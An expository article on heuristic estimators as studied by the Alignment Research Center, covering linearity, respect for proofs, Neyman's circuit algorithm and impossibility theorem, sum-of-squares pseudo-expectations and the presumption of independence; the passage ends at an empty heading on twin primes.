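# Desired properties of heuristic estimators and the tensions among them

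## What a heuristic estimator is and how it should behave

A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical algorithm for guessing the values of mathematical expressions. It takes an expression and arguments about it that may fall well short of a proof, and returns one number as its best guess. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on AI safety, proposed the idea in 2022. Nobody has yet built a satisfactory estimator. Much of the work so far has gone into stating the properties one would need, and some of the proposed properties are hard to combine.

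Mathematicians often estimate quantities whose values they cannot prove. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the number of primes between e^N and e^N + 1000N, where N is one billion. By the prime number theorem, about one in ln x integers near a large number x is prime. Near e^N, that is one in N, or one in a billion. The interval contains a trillion integers, so the estimate is about 1,000 primes.

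The authors are quite confident that the true count lies between 500 and 2,000, barring some regularity in the primes that nobody has noticed. If each integer in the interval were prime independently of the others, with probability one in a billion, the count would typically differ from 1,000 by only about 32. But the integers have about 434 million digits each, and there may be no way to prove these bounds except by checking the integers by brute force, which no computer could finish.

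### The inputs, the output and the comparison with proof

A heuristic estimator, written G for "guesser", takes two inputs. The first is Y, a formally specified real-valued expression, such as a sum, a count, or the average output of a circuit. The second is Π, a set of heuristic arguments π₁, …, πₘ, each a formal piece of reasoning or computation about Y. The output, G(Y | Π), is an estimate of Y in light of those arguments. G also has to be efficient, since a program with unlimited time could often compute Y directly and ignore the arguments.

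Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) gave the original definition in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. They began with statements, for which the estimator returns a probability, and then generalised to quantities. The general version still covers statements, because a statement can be given the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and the estimate of that value serves as its probability.

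The closest existing thing to a heuristic estimator is a proof verifier, a program that takes a formal statement and a purported proof and checks whether the proof establishes the statement. It outputs true, false, or a question mark for "not settled". A verifier given the argument about primes above returns the question mark, as it would for gibberish. G always returns a number, even when it is given no arguments.

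A good heuristic estimator G would do a verifier's job as a special case, because if an argument contains a proof that Y lies between two bounds, G's estimate should lie between them too. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis with a chapter on the subject, accordingly treats heuristic arguments as a generalisation of proofs. Logicians have formal languages for proofs, and they agree that a verifier should accept only correct proofs and that there should be proofs for it to accept. A heuristic estimator needs a formal language for arguments and standards of its own, but neither is settled.

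The bare definition excludes very little. A program that accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds and returns the midpoint of the tightest ones counts as a heuristic estimator, though Christiano, Neyman and Xu call it extremely unreasonable. Suppose that A and B are each 0 or 1, but their definitions are so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about either of them or how they relate. A sensible guess for the product AB is 1/4, because AB is 1 only if both A and B are 1, but the program returns 1/2, the midpoint of the bounds 0 and 1.

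### Why a set of arguments, and who supplies them

A verifier needs only one valid proof to settle a question, but good heuristic arguments can support opposite conclusions. If Alice gives a good reason to think a statement is true and Bob gives a good reason to think it is false, we want an overall guess that takes both into account. This is why a heuristic estimator takes a set of arguments as input. Combining estimates based on different arguments into one estimate, called merging, has turned out to be one of the hardest parts of the project.

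A later argument can also completely overturn an earlier estimate. For example, someone estimating how many pairs (x, x + 1) consist of two primes will conclude that there are infinitely many if they treat the two events as independent and multiply their probabilities. Once they learn that one of any two consecutive integers is even, their estimate falls to the single pair (2, 3).

A subtler case is Fermat's equation with exponent 3, a³ + b³ = c³, which has no solution in positive integers. If we treat "is a sum of two cubes" and "is a cube" as unrelated properties of a number, the estimated probability of a solution is 1. But an algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, and careful analysis shows that every large solution must arise in this way from smaller ones. Since there are no small solutions, there are no large ones either, and the estimate changes from 1 to 0.

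Christiano, Neyman and Xu separate two sources of doubt about an estimate. One is chance, since an interval expected to contain one pair of twin primes (primes that differ by 2) may easily contain none or two. The other is that somebody may notice a relationship the estimate left out. An estimator's probabilities measure only the first, so an estimated probability of 1 does not mean certainty. This is also why they do not require estimates to be calibrated (right as often as the stated probabilities imply).

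G turns the arguments it receives into an estimate but does not look for arguments itself, much as a verifier checks proofs that others have found. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues note that the estimate is only as sophisticated as those arguments. It therefore depends heavily on whoever finds them. Someone could, for instance, supply only the arguments that push the estimate upward.

It also raises the question whether a good argument always exists. The mathematician Timothy Gowers holds that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. ARC's programme relies on a similar assumption. In his post *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes two bets: that all computational phenomena have good explanations, and that finding the explanations is not much harder than finding the phenomena. He thinks the first is very likely true and gives the second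 less than even odds.

### Twenty digits

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues use a small example to show how G should respond to arguments. In it, d₆(√n) is the sixth digit of √n after the decimal point, and Y is the sum of these digits for n = 101, 102, …, 120.

With no arguments, each digit might as well be any of 0 to 9, and the average of those is 4.5. Twenty digits at 4.5 each give G(Y | ∅) = 90, where ∅ is the empty set. (Strictly, as the authors concede in a footnote, G would probably need a short argument pointing out that there are twenty terms and that 4.5 is the right guess for each.)

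Now let π₁₀₁ be a short proof of the first digit in the sum. Since 10.049875² < 101 < 10.049876², √101 begins 10.049875, so its sixth decimal digit is 5. Given this proof, the estimator should change its estimate for that digit and leave the other nineteen at 4.5, which gives 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the second digit is 4 brings the estimate to 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5 = 90. The table shows the estimate as the remaining digits are proved.

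| Digits proved | Their sum | Digits still at 4.5 | Estimate of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 20 | 90 |
| first 1 | 5 | 19 | 90.5 |
| first 2 | 9 | 18 | 90 |
| first 7 | 19 | 13 | 77.5 |
| first 10 | 37 | 10 | 82 |
| first 16 | 72 | 4 | 90 |
| all 20 | 78 | 0 | 78 |

The final estimate is exactly right, as it should be once the arguments amount to a full computation, but the estimates do not approach 78 steadily. The first proof moves the estimate away from 78, though the proof is correct. After seven digits the estimate is within half a point of the truth, and after sixteen it is back at its initial value. None of this is evidence against G. The sum of twenty random digits typically differs from 90 by about 13, so a true value of 78 is unremarkable.

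An argument can be useful without determining a digit exactly. Suppose that π′₁₀₁ shows only that √101 lies between 10.049875 and 10.049879. The sixth digit is then 5, 6, 7 or 8. (The paper says "seventh digit" here, evidently by mistake.) The best guess for the digit becomes 6.5, and the estimate of Y becomes 6.5 + 19 × 4.5 = 92. The arguments intended for serious use would be far more complicated than either of these, and their effect on the estimate would be much harder to work out.

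### A best guess about something that is not random

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues read 90.5 as a subjective expectation, meaning the estimate that a reasonable observer who knew only what is in Π would make. It isn't the value of Y, which is 78, or the average result of any experiment.

They illustrate this with a coin. Somebody picks a number p uniformly between 0 and 1, makes a coin that lands heads with probability p, and flips it. An observer who knows only the procedure should give heads a probability of 1/2, one who also knows p should give p, and one who saw the coin land should give 1 or 0. The three give different probabilities for the same flip, but none is mistaken, because each answer follows from what that observer knows.

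People reason in the same way about mathematical facts, which involve no chance. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's overview of the current agenda, describes subjective probability as the best guess of a smart gambler with limited computing power. Such a gambler, not having computed the trillionth digit of π, would put 50 per cent on its being even, although the digit is fixed.

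In this respect G(Y | Π) resembles a conditional expectation E[X | A], the average of a random quantity X over the outcomes in which the event A happens, with Π in the role of A. But Y has only one value, so there is no set of possible outcomes to average over. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help either. It gives every provable truth a probability of 1 from the start, so its answer to the digit problem would always be 78.

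Expectations obey a number of laws automatically because they are averages, but an estimator is a program and obeys only the laws its designer manages to build in. One of the mildest requirements in the literature is that G should estimate a constant correctly, so that G(2 | Π) = 2. This does not guarantee that G(2 · 2 | Π) = 4, because 2 · 2 is a different expression and G may lack the argument that evaluates it. "Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" (2022) uses Ẽ for the estimator. The notation changed to G in 2024 to stress that estimates and expected values are importantly different.

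Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is probably the best-known alternative way to assign probabilities in mathematics. A logical inductor assigns a probability to every logical statement and revises it as proofs come in, giving more weight to methods that have predicted well so far. Christiano, Neyman and Xu object that such a system learns from track records and does not assess the argument itself. A good heuristic argument for the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2) would not change the system's probability for the conjecture, though the system might come to give weight to arguments of that type after enough of them had succeeded. G should take the argument's content into account immediately.

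### Properties first, algorithm later

Christiano, Neyman and Xu set out the project in 2022 but left open its main question of whether an estimator can accept intuitively valid arguments without also accepting spurious ones. Neyman's thesis addressed part of that question for boolean circuits. The three wrote the 2024 paper with Jacob Hilton and Andrea Lincoln, and it reports work mostly from 2023. Throughout, ARC has mainly been interested in understanding neural networks. Its research has since moved to other formulations, though the *Mike's-Eye View* traces the current one back to heuristic estimation.

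Nobody has a heuristic estimator of this kind, but it is still useful to list the properties it should have. Alignment Research Center's *Research update*, a summary of the 2024 paper, explains that formal properties let us ask whether a polynomial-time algorithm can satisfy them, which is a mathematical question with an answer. Without them, we can only ask what a reasonable estimator would do in particular cases, and people will disagree about that.

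The 2022 paper also proposes a different test, which uses a collection of informal arguments that experts find convincing, along with the estimates they support. The test measures how many of these estimates a candidate reproduces, even when it is also given misleading arguments. The plan was to keep some of the examples private, since a candidate could otherwise pass by having the answers written into it.

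Their list of desirable properties has six entries:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Under linearity, G(aX + bY | Π) = a·G(X | Π) + b·G(Y | Π) for all constants a and b.
- Under respect for proofs, anyone with a proof that Y ≥ 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of Y at or above 0, whatever other arguments are present.
- An argument that is irrelevant to Y leaves the estimate of Y unchanged.
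- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- Under the presumption of independence, the estimate of a product is the product of the estimates unless some argument shows that the factors are related.

The authors knew of no estimator with all six, and they stated the fourth and the last only informally. The 2024 paper adds a further idea, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, and tries several ways of making it exact:

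- Under iterated estimation, G's estimate of what it would return given more arguments equals its present estimate.
- Under error orthogonality, G's estimate of the product of its error on one quantity and its own estimate of any other quantity is zero, provided that those estimates use no arguments beyond the ones behind the first.
- Under X-accuracy, the estimator's error averages zero over a stated distribution of expressions when multiplied by X, an easily computed predictor; multiaccuracy requires this for every predictor in a set, and self-accuracy requires it for the estimator's own output.

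Christiano, Hilton and colleagues still think a good estimator should satisfy some version of the idea, but they were not satisfied with any version they tried.

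## Linearity and respect for proofs

Linearity and respect for proofs are the most developed of the proposed properties. Both have exact statements, and Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives an efficient algorithm that satisfies versions of them for Boolean circuits. The algorithm's estimates are still poor, and working through its steps shows how much the two properties leave unspecified.

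### The exact statements

Christiano and colleagues kept linearity and respect for proofs in their 2024 paper, along with the requirement on constants, which many derivations also need. The requirement on constants is that G(c | Π) = c for every Π if the expression is simply a number c written out. Linearity requires that G(aX + bY | Π) = a·G(X | Π) + b·G(Y | Π) for every Π. Respect for proofs requires that a proof that Y ≥ 0 yield an argument π such that G(Y | Π) ≥ 0 for every Π that contains π.

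Linearity lets an estimator estimate a sum one term at a time, as in the example of the twenty digits. The same Π appears on both sides of the equation, so all the estimates in the sum must use the same arguments.

The condition "for every Π that contains π" makes respect for proofs a strong requirement. Once Π contains π, no further argument may lower the estimate of Y below 0, even if an opponent chose that argument to mislead. By contrast, a later argument can completely overturn an ordinary heuristic argument.

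The requirement on constants is weak by itself. An estimator that returns c for the numeral c and 0 for every other expression has correct constants, but it estimates 2 · 2, which is not a numeral, at 0. Linearity fixes this case, since we can read 2 · 2 as the constant 2 times the expression 2, which gives 2 × G(2 | Π) = 4. Linearity does not fix (1 + 1) · (1 + 1). It gives G(1 + 1 | Π) = 2, but it does not apply to a product in which neither factor is a numeral, so the estimator has to be given a proof that the product is 4.

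We let the estimator get such things wrong, even though it could just do the multiplication, because its job is to take account of the arguments in Π. If it also did calculations of its own, we could no longer tell which arguments its estimate was based on.

### Equal expressions and proved bounds

A proof that X = Y yields proofs that X − Y ≥ 0 and Y − X ≥ 0. Respect for proofs turns these into two arguments such that G(X − Y | Π) ≥ 0 and G(Y − X | Π) ≥ 0 for every Π that contains both. By linearity, the left-hand sides are G(X | Π) − G(Y | Π) and its negative, so G(X | Π) = G(Y | Π).

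Neither linearity nor respect for proofs is enough on its own to guarantee equal estimates for two quantities that have been proved equal. A linear estimator that does not respect proofs could give different estimates to two formulas for the same number, however many proofs of their equality it received. If an estimator respects proofs but is not linear, proofs that X − Y ≥ 0 and Y − X ≥ 0 would keep its estimates of both differences at or above 0, but those estimates need not be related to its separate estimates of X and Y.

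Proved bounds work in the same way. A proof that l ≤ Y ≤ h gives an argument that keeps the estimate of Y − l at or above 0. By linearity, that estimate equals G(Y | Π) − l · G(1 | Π), and since G(1 | Π) = 1, it follows that G(Y | Π) ≥ l. The same steps applied to h − Y give G(Y | Π) ≤ h. If l and h are equal, the estimate must equal Y exactly, so once a complete calculation of Y is given as a proof, further arguments can't change the estimate.

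When l and h differ, the properties allow any value between them. In the digit example, a proof that the sixth decimal of √101 is 5, 6, 7 or 8 confines the estimate to the range from 5 to 8. Both 6.5, the sensible guess, and 5.01 satisfy the properties.

### Which proofs count

Respect for proofs is a family of properties, one for each proof system. Christiano and colleagues pointed this out in 2022 and said that they were looking for estimators that respect as many proofs as possible. The choice of proof system matters because a fact with a short proof under one set of axioms and rules may have only a very long proof, or none, under another. G has to read its arguments and finish in reasonable time, so it can't use extremely long proofs.

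An inconsistent proof system could prove both Y ≥ 1 and Y ≤ 0. No number is at least 1 and at most 0, so no estimator with correct constants and linearity could respect every proof in that system.

Neyman's version of respect for proofs covers only linear inequalities, because a reasonable estimate can contradict some other kinds of proved statement. Suppose someone proves that a quantity is either below 1/3 or above 2/3, without settling which. An estimate of 1/2 contradicts this statement but is a reasonable way to split the difference. Neyman justifies the restriction by noting that if every possibility an observer considers satisfies a linear inequality, then the average of those possibilities does too, so a best guess should satisfy it. The same is true of convex constraints in general (those for which any average of allowed points is also allowed). He sketches an extension to them,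 though in general the algorithm could then satisfy the constraints only to within a small tolerance.

### The midpoint estimator

The estimator that returns the midpoint of the tightest proved bounds is a good first test case. It returns 0 by convention when it has no bounds, so it estimates the number 7 as 0 until it is given the trivial proof that 7 ≤ 7 ≤ 7. On a strict reading, then, it does not have correct constants.

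It does respect proofs. If one of the arguments proves Y ≥ 0, then the highest lower bound is at least 0 and the upper bound can't be smaller than that, so their average is at least 0.

The midpoint estimator is not linear. Let A and B again be the two bits about which nobody can prove anything except that each is 0 or 1. Each of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) is also 0 or 1, and no better bounds are available for any of them, so the estimator gives each one 1/2. But exactly one of the four products equals 1 whatever A and B are, so there is a one-line proof that their sum is 1. The estimator therefore gives the sum 1, while its estimates of the four products add up to 2.

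The table sets these estimates beside three others that do add up.

| Expression | Midpoint | Even split | A and B always equal | A and B never equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A(1 − B) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (1 − A)B | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (1 − A)(1 − B) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Sum of the estimates | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Linearity excludes only the midpoint column. In each of the other three, A and B both have an estimate of 1/2, all four products stay between 0 and 1, and the sum is correct. With A and B at 1/2, any estimate from 0 to 1/2 works for AB, and it determines the other three. Most people would choose 1/4, but that requires the presumption of independence, which is a separate property.

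### Linearity and proofs for circuits

Neyman restricts the problem to Boolean circuits, which combine n input bits through logic gates such as AND and OR to produce one output bit. The heuristic estimator estimates the acceptance probability p(C), the fraction of the 2ⁿ possible inputs on which the circuit C outputs 1. Fixing some of the input bits gives a smaller circuit. For example, C[x₁ = 0] is C with its first input bit set to 0.

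Since half of all inputs have x₁ = 0 and half have x₁ = 1, p(C) is always the average of p(C[x₁ = 0]) and p(C[x₁ = 1]). Linearity for circuits requires the estimates to obey the same rule, for every input bit and every Π:

G(C | Π) = ½ · (G(C[xᵢ = 0] | Π) + G(C[xᵢ = 1] | Π)).

If we apply the rule repeatedly until every input bit is fixed, the estimate for C must equal the average of 2ⁿ estimates, one for each possible input. These estimates need not match the circuit's outputs on those inputs, even though the outputs are easy to compute.

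Respect for proofs now covers several circuits at once. It requires a polynomial-time procedure (one whose running time is bounded by a fixed power of its input length) that takes circuits C₁, …, Cₖ and a proof that a₁p(C₁) + … + aₖp(Cₖ) ≤ b, where the a's and b are rational numbers. The procedure must output an argument π such that the estimates satisfy the same inequality whenever Π contains π. Two such inequalities, one in each direction, can express that two circuits have the same acceptance probability.

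### How the algorithm works

Neyman's algorithm, G_lin, accepts proofs of linear inequalities as arguments and discards everything else. It has four steps.

1. It checks each argument. If the argument is a valid proof of a linear inequality between acceptance probabilities, the algorithm adds the inequality to a list.
2. It adds the equations that must hold between circuits derived from the same original circuit. If the list mentions C, C[x₁ = 0] and C[x₁ = 1], for example, it adds p(C[x₁ = 0]) + p(C[x₁ = 1]) = 2p(C).
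3. It finds one set of numbers, an estimate for each circuit on the list, that satisfies the whole list. Any polynomial-time method for linear programming (solving systems of linear inequalities) will do, and Neyman uses the ellipsoid method.
4. Only now does it use the circuit whose acceptance probability it has to estimate. It builds a simple model of the original circuit's output on each input, chosen to reproduce the numbers from step 3, and returns the model's average over the inputs that the question concerns.

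The model in step 4 has one coefficient for each circuit on the list that derives from the original. Each of these circuits corresponds to the group of inputs that agree with the bits it fixes. The model's prediction for an input is the sum of the coefficients of all the groups that contain it.

A single AND gate is small enough to do by hand. Let C output 1 only if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and let Π consist of proofs that p(C) = 1/4, p(C[x₁ = 1]) = 1/2 and p(C[x₂ = 1]) = 1/2. Step 2 adds nothing, because no equation links these three quantities in every circuit, and step 3 has only one solution. For step 4, let β₀ be the coefficient for all inputs, β₁ the one for inputs with x₁ = 1, and β₂ the one for inputs with x₂ = 1. The model's averages must match the proved values:

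- β₀ + ½β₁ + ½β₂ = 1/4
- β₀ + β₁ + ½β₂ = 1/2
- β₀ + ½β₁ + β₂ = 1/2

The solution is β₀ = −1/4 and β₁ = β₂ = 1/2. The model therefore predicts 3/4 for the input (1, 1), where the true output is 1. The true output is 0 for the other three inputs, and the model predicts 1/4 for (1, 0) and (0, 1) and −1/4 for (0, 0). The four predictions average 1/4, as they should, and the two with x₁ = 1 average 1/2.

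In larger cases, the list may contain many circuits derived from the same original, so step 2 needs a systematic way to find the equations between them. The algorithm builds a square matrix M with one row and one column for each such circuit, where the entry for two circuits is the fraction of inputs that belong to both of their groups. Neyman proves that multiplying each circuit's true acceptance probability by the fraction of inputs in its group always gives a vector that is a linear combination of the columns of M. The algorithm imposes the same condition on its estimates, with one equation for each direction perpendicular to all the columns, which ensures that step 4 always has a solution.

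### The theorem

Neyman proves that G_lin satisfies the circuit versions of both properties above and runs in time polynomial in the length of its input. The proof uses no unproved assumptions.

The running time analysis mainly requires that step 3 always has a solution. The true acceptance probabilities are one, because they satisfy every inequality on the list. The algorithm doesn't need these probabilities as input, since their existence guarantees that the region is not empty and the ellipsoid method will find some point in it.

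Respect for proofs holds because step 4 reproduces the numbers from step 3 for every circuit on the list, and those numbers obey every proved inequality. The argument π is the proof. Linearity holds because the first three steps do not depend on the question. The estimates for C, C[x₁ = 0] and C[x₁ = 1] all come from one model of the same original circuit, and the average over all inputs is the mean of the averages over inputs with x₁ = 0 and inputs with x₁ = 1.

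The algorithm can give informative estimates when the proofs are well chosen. Neyman's main example is a type of logical formula that joins k clauses with AND, where each clause is an OR of three variables or negated variables. If the variables stay in place and the negations are chosen at random, a fixed input violates each clause with probability 1/8, so the average acceptance probability over all choices of negations is (7/8)ᵏ. A more refined average, φᵢ, includes only the formulas that negate the variable xᵢ in the same places as the given formula, and it is also easy to compute. If G_lin receives proofs of all these averages, its estimate is (7/8)ᵏ plus the sum of the differences φᵢ − (7/8)ᵏ.

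For the formula (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or x₄), the starting value is (7/8)² = 49/64. φ₁ is 48/64 because x₁ appears with opposite signs in the two clauses, and φ₂ is 50/64 because x₂ appears with the same sign in both. The other two variables each appear only once and change nothing. The corrections of −1/64 and +1/64 cancel, so the estimate stays at 49/64, while the true value is 48/64. The corrections do help over many formulas. Neyman generated ten thousand random formulas with ten variables and five clauses, and the estimates explained 78 per cent of the variance in the true acceptance probabilities.

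### Arbitrary estimates

When the proofs do not completely determine the numbers, step 3 returns whichever point in the allowed region the ellipsoid method happens to stop at, and there is no reason to prefer that point to the others.

The algorithm also defaults to an estimate of 0 when no argument mentions a circuit or anything derived from the same original, because the sum in step 4 then has no terms. It can therefore assign 0 to both a circuit and its negation, although their acceptance probabilities must add up to 1. It can also assign 0 to a circuit built to output 1 on every input. These estimates don't violate the theorem, because nobody has supplied the proofs that would rule them out. Even a gate-for-gate copy of a circuit counts as a different circuit until somebody submits a proof that the two have the same acceptance probability.

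Neyman considers a less arbitrary choice, the centroid (average point) of the allowed region. To keep the region bounded, he requires every acceptance probability to lie between 0 and 1. An algorithm can approximate the centroid efficiently by sampling points from the region. With only these bounds on three circuits C₁, C₂ and C₃, the region is a cube and its centroid gives each circuit an estimate of 1/2, which seems right.

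Now let C be the circuit that outputs 1 when all three do, and suppose the estimator is given two bounds on p(C) that hold for any three circuits. C cannot accept more inputs than any one of them, so p(C) is at most p(C₁), p(C₂) and p(C₃). It is also at least p(C₁) + p(C₂) + p(C₃) − 2, because the fraction of inputs C rejects is at most the sum of the fractions the three circuits reject. These bounds carry no information about C₁, but they move the centroid and raise the estimate of p(C₁) from 1/2 to 14/25.

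This happens because some values of the three probabilities allow a wider range for p(C) than others. If all three are 0.1, p(C) can be anywhere from 0 to 0.1. If all three are 0.9, it can be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, a range twice as wide. The new dimension therefore makes the region thicker where the probabilities are high, which shifts the average point upward. The region has volume 5/24 and the integral of p(C₁) over it is 7/60, so the average of p(C₁) is 14/25. Anyone could shift the estimate this way by mentioning auxiliary circuits, without learning anything about the original ones.

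### Why some estimates must leave the range from 0 to 1

Respect for proofs only partly fixes the estimate of −1/4 for the AND gate on the input (0, 0). Given a proof that this particular value is at least 0, the algorithm will return an estimate of at least 0. But the property cannot turn one proof that all the values are at least 0 into a single argument that makes every estimate at least 0. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ values, and submitting a separate proof for each would take exponentially long.

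The AND gate also shows what happens if an estimator never gives negative estimates. Let v₀₀, v₀₁, v₁₀ and v₁₁ be its estimates for the four inputs. The proved averages require that all four add up to 1, that v₁₀ + v₁₁ = 1 and that v₀₁ + v₁₁ = 1. Subtracting the second and third equations from the first gives v₀₀ + v₀₁ = 0 and v₀₀ + v₁₀ = 0. If no estimate is negative, then v₀₀, v₀₁ and v₁₀ are all 0 and v₁₁ is 1, so the three averages alone force the estimator to give the circuit's exact output on every input.

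Neyman turns this effect into an impossibility theorem. He calls an estimator 0-1 bounded if 0 ≤ G(C | Π) ≤ 1 for every circuit C and every set of arguments Π, and proves that unless P = PP, no polynomial-time algorithm satisfies linearity, respect for proofs and 0-1 boundedness together. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve. PP is a larger class that includes deciding whether a formula is true on more than half of its inputs. If they were equal, a polynomial-time algorithm could count a formula's satisfying inputs exactly, which would astonish complexity theorists.

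The proof shows how such an estimator could do the counting. For any formula of the three-variable type above, with k clauses, the proof builds a larger circuit that reads extra input bits to decide which variables are negated. There is a short proof that this circuit's acceptance probability is (7/8)ᵏ. For each clause and each of its eight possible negation patterns, the proof then fixes the pattern and sets the clause's three variables to make the clause false. The circuit then outputs 0 whatever its other inputs are, which gives 8k more short proofs.

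Suppose we give the estimator arguments made from all these proofs. Any input on which the circuit outputs 0 has a false clause, so it belongs to one of the 8k groups. Respect for proofs makes the estimate for that whole group 0, so the estimates for its individual inputs average 0 by linearity. Boundedness rules out negative estimates, so the estimates in the group are all 0. On inputs where the circuit outputs 1, boundedness keeps the estimates at or below 1. No estimate therefore exceeds the circuit's true output. But the estimates must average (7/8)ᵏ over all inputs, which is the true average, so every estimate equals the true output. If we then fix the extra bits to match the original formula, linearity gives the exact fraction of inputs that satisfy it.

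The theorem needs all of its hypotheses. If we drop the time limit, a program that tries all the inputs and counts has all three properties. If we drop boundedness, G_lin satisfies the remaining hypotheses. An estimator that always answers 1/2 is linear and bounded, but it respects no useful proofs. An efficient estimator can be bounded and respect proofs if it gives up linearity, for instance by requiring every number in step 3 to lie between 0 and 1 and clipping any other estimate to that range.

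Christiano and colleagues had already encountered estimates outside the range from 0 to 1 in 2022. Their estimator for circuits, which tracks whichever correlations its arguments single out, often returned such values. They wanted a better estimator that would satisfy their whole list of properties. Neyman's theorem shows that, unless P = PP, any efficient replacement that is linear and respects proofs will also return values outside this range for some circuit and some arguments.

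### Pseudo-expectations

Another well-studied way in computer science to make estimates that are linear and respect a class of proofs comes from the sum-of-squares method for systems of polynomial equations. The basic task is to find real numbers at which every polynomial in a given list equals 0, as Barak explains in *SOS Lecture 1*. This is hard in general, because logical puzzles of the kind above can be written as such systems.

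The method looks for a pseudo-expectation rather than for a solution directly. A pseudo-expectation is a rule that assigns a number G(q) to every polynomial q up to some even degree d, as if G(q) were the average of q over a random solution. The rule must be linear, with G(1) = 1. It must treat the given equations as true, and it must give at least 0 to the square of any polynomial of degree at most d/2. A real average over solutions meets these conditions, but so do some rules that are not the average over any set of solutions. For a fixed degree, searching for such a rule is a manageable optimisation problem.

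The requirement on squares makes the estimator respect a particular kind of proof. One can prove that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares, using the given equations to simplify. If the squares have degree at most d, the estimator assigns each of them at least 0, and by linearity it assigns their sum at least 0 too. The monograph *Semialgebraic Proofs and Efficient Algorithm Design* treats the proof system and the algorithm as formal duals, and interprets the algorithm's outputs as generalised expectations.

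The smallest instructive case has three variables x₁, x₂ and x₃, each equal to 1 or −1, so that the equations are xᵢ² = 1. Let the degree be 2, let G give 0 to each variable, and let it give −1/2 to each of the products x₁x₂, x₁x₃ and x₂x₃. This is a legitimate pseudo-expectation. For any polynomial h = a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃, the estimate of h² comes to

a₀² + ½(a₁ − a₂)² + ½(a₁ − a₃)² + ½(a₂ − a₃)²,

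which is never negative.

Expanding (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² gives 3 plus twice the sum of the three products, so its estimate is 3 + 2 × (−3/2) = 0. But the sum of three odd numbers is odd, so the square is always 1 or 9. The estimate is nonnegative, as it should be for a square, yet below 1, the smallest value this square can take.

We can also think of the variables as placing three people in two rooms. At most two of the three pairs can be in different rooms, but the pseudo-expectation gives each pair a 3/4 chance of separation, for an average of 2¼ separated pairs.

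The missing fact does have a sum-of-squares proof, at degree 4. Let f = 1 + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃. Multiplying out f² and replacing every xᵢ² by 1 gives 4f, so f = (f/2)² and cannot be negative. Since (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² = 1 + 2f, the square of the sum is at least 1. A pseudo-expectation of degree 4 must respect this proof, so it cannot give all three products the value −1/2, and the lowest value it can give all three is −1/3.

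In practice, respect for proofs depends on the proof system. For example, going from degree 2 to degree 4 admits more proofs, removes some wrong estimates, and takes more computation. Barak and Steurer (2016), in *Proofs, beliefs and algorithms through the lens of Sum of Squares*, describe this as refining beliefs. They give the example of a random network with a hidden group of points that are all connected to one another. At first the algorithm's beliefs about which points belong to the group are as uncertain as they can be. With more computation, they become consistent with stronger and stronger proof systems until they settle on the right group, although the algorithm has received no new information.

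A heuristic estimator takes proofs as input, whereas a pseudo-expectation does not. A pseudo-expectation of degree d respects every sum-of-squares proof up to that degree, including proofs that no one has written down. G_lin respects any proof of a linear inequality, but only once it has been given the proof.

### How much freedom remains

Even perfect respect for proofs would not be enough to determine a good estimate. For the three variables above, the true average of each product could be anything from −1/3 (if the three are never all equal and the six remaining cases are equally likely) to 1 (if they are always equal). No proof about ±1 variables in general can narrow this range, because every value in it is the average for some distribution. With no other information, most people would guess 0, since they would have no reason to expect any two of the variables to agree or differ. But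 a guess of 0.9 satisfies linearity and respect for proofs equally well.

Even among algorithms, the two properties leave considerable freedom. G_lin and the centroid version both satisfy them, and both accept the proof itself as the argument, so any fixed weighted average of their outputs also satisfies them. Where the two disagree, different weights give a range of further estimators between them, all equally acceptable by this standard.

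Both properties are consistency conditions. Linearity relates estimates to one another, and respect for proofs rules out values that a proof has shown to be impossible. Neither requires an estimator to respond to an argument that falls short of a proof, although such arguments were the reason for wanting heuristic estimators.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a circuit that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits, and outputs 1 if the first 128 bits, read as a number, are larger than the last 128. Treating the inputs to each component of SHA-256 as independent and random gives an acceptance probability of 1/2, which hardly anyone would dispute. But there is probably no short proof that the true value lies even between 1/3 and 2/3. Given this argument, G_lin would discard it because it is not a proof, and return 0.

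## The presumption of independence

The estimate of 1/2 for the SHA-256 circuit relies on presuming that quantities are independent, a step that isn't allowed in a proof. Christiano and colleagues give examples about primes, hash functions and colliding pool balls in which this is the only step that isn't ordinary deduction, and they treat it as a separate property.

### The property and its informal condition

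The presumption of independence requires that

G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π) · G(Y | Π)

whenever the arguments in Π "do not provide any reason to think that X and Y are related". The equation is exact, but this condition keeps the property informal. Nobody has said precisely when an argument amounts to such a reason. The property also gives no estimate for XY once there is a reason, and this turns out to be the harder half of the problem.

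The covariance of two random quantities, Cov(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The presumption of independence amounts to guessing that the covariance is 0. The argument for 0 is that someone who has to guess without knowing how X and Y relate has no reason to choose a positive covariance over a negative one.

Christiano and colleagues credit the idea to the mathematician Terence Tao, who in 2012 stated two rules for reasoning about numbers as if their properties were chance events. His basic heuristic says that events with no obvious reason to be strongly correlated should behave as if they were independent. His advanced heuristic says that events with some obvious correlation, but no others that anyone suspects, should behave as if they were independent once we account for whatever causes that correlation. Tao's "obvious" is imprecise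 in the same way as "any reason". Mathematicians can use judgment to decide what counts as obvious, but an algorithm would need a rule.

### Twin primes

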